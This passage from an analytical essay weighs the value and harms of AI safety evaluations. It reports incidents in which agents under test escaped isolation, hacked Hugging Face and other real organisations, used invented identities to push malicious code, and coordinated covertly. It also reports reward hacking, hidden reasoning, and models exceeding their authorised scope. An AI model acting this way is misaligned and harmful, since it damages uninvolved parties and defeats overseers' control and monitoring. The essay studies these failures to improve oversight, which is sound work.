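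Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. Desai and colleagues have released their data, so a team with a new benchmark can make the comparison with fairly little effort, which would help avoid collecting the same information twice.

### A rule for moving effort

Economics has a standard rule for dividing a budget, which is to move effort from one use to another until the last unit adds the same value in each. Here, the value is the improvement that evaluation makes to decisions. Write x for the spending on each kind and V′(x) for the gain from one more unit. The best division satisfies

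V′(x) for capability = V′(x) for propensity = V′(x) for societal impact.

Suppose spending x million dollars is worth 3√x for capability evaluations, 2√x for propensity evaluations and √x for societal impact evaluations. These values are invented, but the square roots reflect the idea that the first tests of each kind provide the most information. With $14 million, the best division is $9 million, $4 million and $1 million, for a total value of 14. An equal split gives about 13.0, and spending it all on capabilities gives 11.2. Even a funder who is sure that capability evaluations are the most valuable should therefore pay for some of the others.

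The next table lists a decision that each kind of measurement could change in each scenario. The numbers in brackets are invented values for the next million dollars spent.

| Kind of evaluation | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Who may use a model that could help attackers (4) | When stronger safeguards must be ready (6) | When to stop building more capable systems (5) |
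| Propensity | Whether to fix an ordinary fault, such as flattery, before release (1) | Which training methods to trust (6) | Whether to halt because systems are hiding their aims (9) |
| Societal impact | How to help young workers and limit mass persuasion (8) | How much work to let AI do unsupervised (3) | How far to limit dependence on AI, so that a halt remains possible (1) |

An optimist who gives the three scenarios probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would value the next million at 4.8 for capability, 4.1 for propensity and 5.1 for societal impact. A pessimist who swaps the probabilities of easy and hard would get 5.1, 6.5 and 3.0. With these numbers, the optimist should spend the money on societal impact and the pessimist on propensity.

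The pessimist's choice depends heavily on the 9 in the table. If systems in the hard scenario recognise the tests and pass them, that number falls to zero and the value of propensity evaluation drops from 6.5 to 2.0, the lowest of the three kinds. People who are most worried about deceptive systems therefore have the most reason to spend their propensity evaluation budget on methods that such systems can't easily fool.

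The rule works poorly for projects that are useless when half finished. A laboratory trial with too few volunteers may show nothing, so funders should compare the whole trial with whatever else the same money would buy. If days of access before release are scarcest, funders should compare capability and propensity tests by what each adds per day. Payroll studies don't need this access.

The three kinds of testing can also make one another more useful. Yu and colleagues combined the rates at which Claude 3 Haiku refused harmful requests with how often people make such requests in real conversations. On a benchmark, the model failed to refuse 2.2 percent of requests about self-harm and 4.9 percent of requests for hateful content. In real use, that means roughly 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hateful content. The gap grows from about twofold to sixfold, so records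 of real use can change which fault a developer should fix first.

### What should come first

The case for putting capabilities first is that testers can measure them and that if-then commitments depend on them. Open Philanthropy adds that people often disagree about risk because they disagree about what AI will soon be able to do. Expert opinion seems a poor substitute for tests. In a 2023 survey that Open Philanthropy cites, the median expert expected AI to be able to do every task by 2048 but every occupation only by 2120, though the two questions are closely related.

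Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, gives four criteria for a worthwhile evaluation and complains that many proposals fail all of them. An evaluation should cover something testers can measure rigorously, be informative at many levels of ability and not just near one pass mark, address a clearly worrying capability, and lead to a useful response.

METR's time horizon does well on the first two, at least until the tasks become too easy for models. The third is more contentious. Ngo thinks many people worry about hacking and deception, but that automated AI research alarms only those who already believe in extreme risks. Daniel Eth replied that many people dismiss those risks because they sound like science fiction, and would take them more seriously if they saw AI doing AI research.

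Ngo's last criterion is the hardest to satisfy. He expects product releases, demonstrations and accidents to prompt more action than evaluations do. If nobody knows how to respond to a test's result, he thinks working that out is often a better use of time than building the test. The allocation rule supports this view because it counts only improvements to decisions.

The forum post *What's the deal with evals* argues that philanthropists shouldn't pay for capability tests that developers would build anyway. This gives charities a good reason to divide their money differently from the field as a whole. If developers already pay for tests of coding and mathematics, a grant for the same work adds little, even though those tests matter. The argument is weaker for tests of severe dangers, which developers may have less commercial reason to build.

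Supporters of putting propensities first point out that two equally capable systems can behave very differently. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers have no reliable way to give a system particular values, so they have to measure how it behaves. Such measurements could also help tell the hard scenario from the easy one. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* says that past evaluation has concentrated on capabilities. If so, there would be more to gain from the next propensity test than from another capability test.

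Propensity testing is a young field. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* introduced a bilogistic model that covered four propensities, one of them a preference for red over blue, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extended the set only in 2026. But the shortage of propensity tests doesn't by itself make new ones useful. Benchmarks disagree about which models are safe, and some models recognise when they are being tested, so the next million in funding might do more good checking existing propensity tests than adding new ones.

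People who would prioritise societal effects point out that AI is already causing harm, including discrimination and leaks of private data, whatever happens with more advanced systems. Developers also report little about these effects, so a modest effort could fill large gaps. Ngo's demand for rigour concerns predictions of economic or scientific impact from tests of a model, not studies that measure effects directly by tracking employment or running experiments on people.

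Research funding can't obtain some of the missing information, however. Outsiders can test a model for bias, but only its developer can disclose how much energy training used or what it paid the people who labelled the data. Just 8 percent of the release reports that Reuel and colleagues examined contained any information about that labour. Requiring developers to disclose such facts would probably achieve more than another research grant.

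## What developers did with test results, 2023 to 2026

A test is worth running only if it can change a decision. Developers have made most of these decisions so far, choosing whether to release a model and how closely to guard it. Anthropic formally tied those choices to tests in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stronger ones as models became more dangerous. In at least five cases since then, a test result or a failure to rule out a danger has affected how a developer released a model.

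| Date | Model | What the developer concluded | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | It might help novices make biological weapons | Released it with stronger safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | "High" for biology, as a precaution | Released it with extra biology safeguards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | "High" for cyberattacks, as a precaution | Released it with extra cyber safeguards |
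| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | "Critical" for cyberattacks | Released it, but kept its full cyber abilities for a small group |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved the public release planned for October |

### Who tested and who decided

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that evaluators found Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that the company's modelling suggested a user might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is more cautious, stating that the company had not established that the model crossed its threshold but could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Anthropic therefore applied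 its third safety level, ASL-3, which added filters on dangerous biological questions and tighter security around the model's weights. The company relied mainly on its own tests, and its policy left the decision to its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer.

OpenAI reasoned similarly two months later about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. A "High" rating means that a product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this, but it applied the safeguards for that level anyway, including automated monitoring for dangerous biology. OpenAI's leaders decide these ratings with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company staff. OpenAI took the same precaution against cyberattacks in February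 2026, according to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

In all three cases, an inconclusive result led developers to take more care rather than falsely reassuring them. The precautions probably also cost them fairly little revenue, at least in biology, because few paying customers ask how to grow a virus.

GPT-6 Astra was a harder case, because many customers want help with computer security. OpenAI's top rating, "Critical", applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company could not rule out that rating in early August and assigned it on 1 September. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

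The UK AI Security Institute had also tested Astra before release. In 29.2 percent of runs with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model completed a simulated attack that nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported these figures on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. OpenAI may have seen them earlier, but the public could not have used them to question the release beforehand.

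GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test stopping a product. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays a report by The Wall Street Journal, says that the model did not reliably stay within what it had permission to do. This was a fault in the model's propensities, while the other four cases concerned capabilities. OpenAI had just paused some of its training after a series of incidents, so it was under unusual pressure to be careful, and the same test result a year earlier might not have stopped the release.

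In the other four cases, the developer released the model and used the results to set the terms of release. That is a benefit, but a smaller one than Anthropic described in 2023, when it argued that evaluation could provide the evidence for stopping.

### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy covered training as well as release. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the safety levels implicitly required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped that requirement.

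Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the change. It argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and reports that a board member preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

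Anthropic's other reason concerned the tests. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), summarises the company's own review of the policy. According to the review, the policy had led Anthropic to build somewhat stronger safeguards and had prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology.

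If-then commitments need a test that can establish whether the "if" has happened. Anthropic could accept an unclear result for Claude Opus 4 because the precaution was a set of filters. If the same result had required it to stop training, caution would have meant giving up far more, and the company would have had a strong reason to read the evidence favourably. Poor tests are therefore a good reason to doubt that a pause rule would work as written, but they don't justify feeling safe without one, because a company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can't rule out that it has.

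Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments, was among those who argued for the change after he joined Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky now thinks making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and maintains a public roadmap for its safety work. Big advances in capability need approval from senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The ASL-3 safeguards remain, so test results still affect how Anthropic releases models. But Mowshowitz calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

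Anthropic had already relaxed a promise about the tests themselves. In 2023, it said it would define its fourth safety level, including "warning sign evaluations", before it reached the third. Obsolete found that the policy in force when Claude Opus 4 came out contained general thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed evaluations. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that it had published its revisions.

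Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing in February that it would not keep its promise to pause, instead of quietly breaking it later. He still thinks the company broke promises that others had relied on, and that this will make future agreements between developers and governments harder. This matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for evaluation, because a developer may withdraw a promised response just as the tests become most relevant.

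### Alfour's case against the evaluators

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argued in 2026 that organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute do more harm than good. He wants funders to stop expanding these organisations' work and thinks it might be right to end it altogether. He has an interest in this conclusion, because ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and he suggests it as a better use of the money.

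He begins with Apollo's explanation of how its work is supposed to help, which assumes that laws require outside audits and make companies act on worrying results. He argues that where no such law exists, nobody has to act on a bad result, and the people who produced it could have been campaigning for the law instead.

Alfour also objects that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side by letting developers continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely this is. He therefore thinks developers should have to prove that their work is safe before they continue. Evaluators can't supply that proof, and the British institute says that it does not aim to declare any system safe.

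Alfour's last objection is that evaluators depend on the companies they test. Developers decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. METR's chief executive has acknowledged that some of its early work fell under non-disclosure agreements, which left METR without formal permission to raise an alarm. Alfour adds that many evaluators used to work for AI developers or later join them, so a harsh report could damage their careers and friendships.

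As far as he knew, no outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted a model before release. If so, this is strong evidence for the rest of his argument.

### Whether an outside test has ever held back a model

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't contradict Alfour, because OpenAI ran the tests itself. The four restricted releases don't clearly contradict him either, since the developers assigned the ratings and relied heavily on their own evidence.

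An early version of Claude Opus 4 is the closest thing to a counterexample. According to Anthropic's Claude 4 system card (2025), Apollo advised against deploying this version, even inside Anthropic, because it found that the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic later released a version that it said was much less deceptive. But Anthropic was free to ignore Apollo's advice, and it might have made the same changes without it, because it had seen similar behaviour in its own tests.

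Other outside tests came too late to delay a release. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models. Anthropic found some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, mostly related to misuse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* notes that these models were already public and that GPT-5 was not available for the tests.

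Outsiders have had a clearer effect on safeguards. In 2026, Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models and in one case got the model to write code showing how to exploit a software flaw. Graham Turner of the technology site Digit reports that Anthropic then trained a new filter, which the company says blocks the method more than 99 percent of the time. However, Amazon is not independent of Anthropic, because it is a major investor in the company.

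The US government has constrained a developer more directly. ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that the Trump administration lifted a ban on Anthropic's models but still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Outsiders can therefore limit a model's use, though a government can do so without any finding from an evaluator.

Alfour is therefore right in a narrow sense, since none of these cases shows an outside test, by itself, stopping a release that the developer wanted to make. He goes too far if he means that outside tests have no effect, because Apollo's warning and Amazon's discovery both preceded changes that made a model safer. Some effects would also be invisible, because a developer that expects an outside test may fix a fault beforehand, and a secrecy agreement may prevent the tester from revealing that a release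 was delayed.

### Replies to Alfour

Several people who discussed his argument thought he had the order wrong, and that testing can come before law. Lawmakers can more easily require audits if competent auditors already exist, and some jurisdictions have since passed AI laws. One commenter compared AI with medicines. In 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public outcry, the United States began requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. On this view, evaluators are preparing for a time when a government wants to regulate AI.

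This reply explains why evaluation could be useful later, but not why voluntary testing would make that happen sooner. One commenter who made the reply also suspected that evaluators need a culture acceptable to the companies, and that this might weaken the evaluators' support for strict laws. Alfour had not shown that this happens.

The argument about personal ties divided people more. A critic pointed out that financial regulators also hire from banks, because few other people understand the business, and said Alfour should judge evaluators by their decisions. Alfour answered that companies conceal much of what they do, so outsiders have to treat relationships as evidence. That is fair, but former jobs and old housemates are weak evidence. The critic found the fear of losing access more convincing, since it gives any evaluator a reason to be polite, whatever their background.

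Another commenter thought accurate results could do harm by making people complacent. Someone who hears that a model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe may stop paying attention, and regret it when a later model can. Evaluators can reduce this risk by saying how long they expect a negative result to hold, but readers may still forget that caveat.

### Outside reviews of developers' safety arguments

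Anthropic's risk reports partly address the complaint about the burden of proof, because they require the company to argue that the risk from its models is low. METR then reviews the argument. The first of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's report and welcomed the exercise, but warned that the methods would not yet be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

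In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) was much more critical of a different Anthropic report. In it, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

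Anthropic's argument relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate that research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that outsiders could check even less than METR could, because Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished tests and monitoring.

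METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests since the release had suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original evidence alone. So the best evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was safe to release in this respect came after Anthropic had released it. The bad argument did no harm this time because its conclusion was true, but the same standard of argument could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

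The possibility that METR said Anthropic had overlooked soon mattered, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed most of the recent speed-up in the company's progress to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. But that figure came from informal polls and interviews, which METR had treated with suspicion in May.

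METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public risk report from August and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who said that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy.

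Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for applying that policy at Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised another report within weeks on the company's status under the policy, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic at least had to explain itself after an outside measurement. But the company would still decide whether it had crossed its own threshold, and the revised policy no longer committed it to pausing if it had.

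Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers also had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Such details are an information hazard, but they could also embarrass a company, and outsiders can't tell how much each concern influenced the redactions.

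### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Signatories to that month's voluntary White House accord also committed to working with outside auditors or evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that evaluators were entering these arrangements without uniform rules and with much less power than the companies. It also quoted Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, who said it was very hard to learn much from results beyond the specific settings tested. Access to a company's records could help, because evaluators could see how its models behave in actual use.

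Anthropic was the first developer to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

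These terms are much better than the earlier ones. On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described a review that METR had agreed to on the earlier terms, before the announcement. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion. Still, a reviewer who knows a company can suppress the review may soften it in advance.

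Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) relays Anthropic's comparison of METR with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR has much less power than those examiners. A bank can't choose its examiners or end their visit, and their agency can order the bank to change. METR can tell the public that Anthropic is taking an unacceptable risk, but it can't make the company stop.

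Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological part of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should be financially independent, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work of another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it has an obvious reason to keep Anthropic happy. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

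METR takes no payment for its assessments, though its *Featured Research* says that companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Taking no payment protects METR from the most direct conflict of interest but leaves it dependent on donors and on developers' continued cooperation. A public fund could pay evaluators without giving developers a say over the budget, but evaluators would still get access only if developers consented or the law required it.

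OpenAI moved more slowly, and first had a dispute with former employees about contact with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that his former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders. Evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less from staff who are afraid to talk.

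Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will place six people in the company for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

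Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can redact confidential information but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones the public knows least about.

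Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded they fell well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have short contracts, no access to the company's internal messaging system, and limits on whom they can interview. METR's assignment is also narrower than the broad survey of misalignment it had proposed. The three dismissed researchers also saw the arrangement as a retreat and warned that it would let OpenAI hide what it wanted.

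None of the four organisations is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Mowshowitz considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. Apollo's four months run into March 2027, so its full findings will arrive too late to influence anything OpenAI released in 2026.

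## Harm caused by testing itself

Tests that change nothing still cost money, so the strict no-regret claim is already false. In 2026, tests also harmed people outside the companies that ran them. AI models meant to attack practice targets in cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part.

### What went wrong

The largest incident took place in July, while OpenAI was testing several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that the company meant to keep isolated reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and some private data. They also took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found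 that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models four days later.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The contractor Irregular had built the test environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left it connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data.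 In another, malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the test, using seven models, and the actions occurred in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Nine of the ten runs used Mythos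 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts left behind by an earlier agent.

A similar case occurred in October despite these reports. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand Russian account, describes an experiment in which the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task involving Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark and told them never to give up. About 40 agents probed Epoch's live website for confidential material. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found the real one again. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

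### What the tests had in common

The three summer cases resemble one another more than their causes suggest.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual safeguards | Reduced | Cyber filters off | Cyber filters off |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Left open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Trouble with the task | Many tasks were impossible | Some models could not reach the practice target | Some instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
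| Monitoring during the test | Monitors of the models' reasoning were not running | Mostly samples checked afterwards | None built for the test |

Impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, ExploitGym. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. METR explains that the benchmark's designers made some tasks impossible by accident, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a software flaw can be exploited.

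An accident that is very rare in any one run can still be likely over a whole testing programme. Anthropic's first search found about one harmful run in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 runs would have a 35 percent chance of including at least one harmful run. This figure is rough because four of the six harmful runs came from the same exercise.

### Did testing create the danger or reveal it?

O'Brien (2026) argues in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* that the break-ins "reveal evaluation flaws, not rogue models". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). In July, Anthropic likewise considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access and asked them to attack.

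OpenAI has the best evidence that much of the danger came from the conditions of the test. After the incident, it measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

In September, Anthropic moved towards the other reading, concluding that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped by itself during the original test, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July. But that model continued its attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

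AISI's results also suggest that faulty tasks were only part of the cause. In some runs, the agent went beyond what the rules allowed even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled this behaviour, but calls it "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover".

Both readings can be true if the harm and the tendency behind it had different causes. These agents would not have attacked Hugging Face in July without the ExploitGym runs, so testing caused that damage. But OpenAI's agents had begun breaking out of their restrictions in May, during training, so the evaluation cannot have created the tendency.

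It is less clear whether the public would have faced the same danger later. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the company's three main incidents. But OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and people can run open models without the developer's filters. Anthropic also learned from the incidents what its planned tests had missed, since its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

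Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the incidents a "significant loss of control" in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The same article cites a United Nations scientific panel, which uses the term for situations where people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for days, but began stopping the runs once it noticed what the agents were doing.

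The harm to Hugging Face and the other organisations counts against the strict no-regret claim whichever reading is right. A persistent model with an impossible task and a way onto the internet could cause the same harm even if alignment were easy. The weak claim is easier to defend, because the known damage was limited and the lessons led several developers and evaluators to close gaps before more capable models arrived. The harm could outweigh these benefits if a more capable model caused the next accident.

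### Why testing before release can come too late

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already." If he is right, a test just before release protects the public, but by then the model has already had chances to do damage inside the company.

The OpenAI case strongly supports him. The model that drove the attack was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have applied. The first sign of trouble came on 12 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, when an agent in training left a note for other agents. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the infrastructure had become more common as training went on, so a test halfway through could have caught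 the trend.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson making a similar point, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Testing earlier would have had little value, though, unless somebody had the job of acting on the results. An OpenAI team noticed the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

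A test during training also exposes the world to the model sooner, and a cybersecurity test is one of the riskier uses of it. Continuous monitoring avoids some of that risk because it covers work the model is doing anyway. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company now requires these monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

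Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, doubts that any of this solves the underlying problem. He told Axios that people will struggle to build a secure enclosure for something much more intelligent than they are.

### When a test becomes a training target

A slower danger arises when developers reward a model for its test scores during training, because the model may learn to raise its score without acquiring the quality the test was meant to measure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The company used a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model learned to earn it by adding excessive disclaimers. Partly for this reason, Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version.

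In this case, the developer noticed the problem because the disclaimers were visible. A model that learned to hide its reasoning from a monitor would be harder to catch. For that reason, Anthropic tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, but it discovered that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs.

Rewarding flawed scores can also make a model more dangerous. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the version from before this training did not misbehave as much. These were ordinary training tasks, not safety evaluations, so the experiment does not show how often safety tests have this effect.

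Readers of published scores usually can't tell whether a developer has trained towards the test. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured how often models cheat for a higher score and found rates of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate is much less reassuring if the model has learned to behave only in scenarios like these than if the developer has removed the tendency to cheat.

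A developer can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training. Anthropic did so when it checked whether newer models reasoned in the same biased way, and found the lowest rates of such reasoning in Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Such a test loses its value once developers start adjusting training until models pass it.

### What publication gives away

Publishing the design of a test can also cause harm. Once OpenAI's agents were online, some read the public paper and code for ExploitGym. Most agents already had the correct answers, but they inferred from the paper that the scorer would also check how they had got them, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the extra attacks could not have raised their scores.

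The evidence that published results help human attackers is weaker. None of these incidents involved anyone who had learned a technique from an evaluation report, though that risk could grow as similar models spread.

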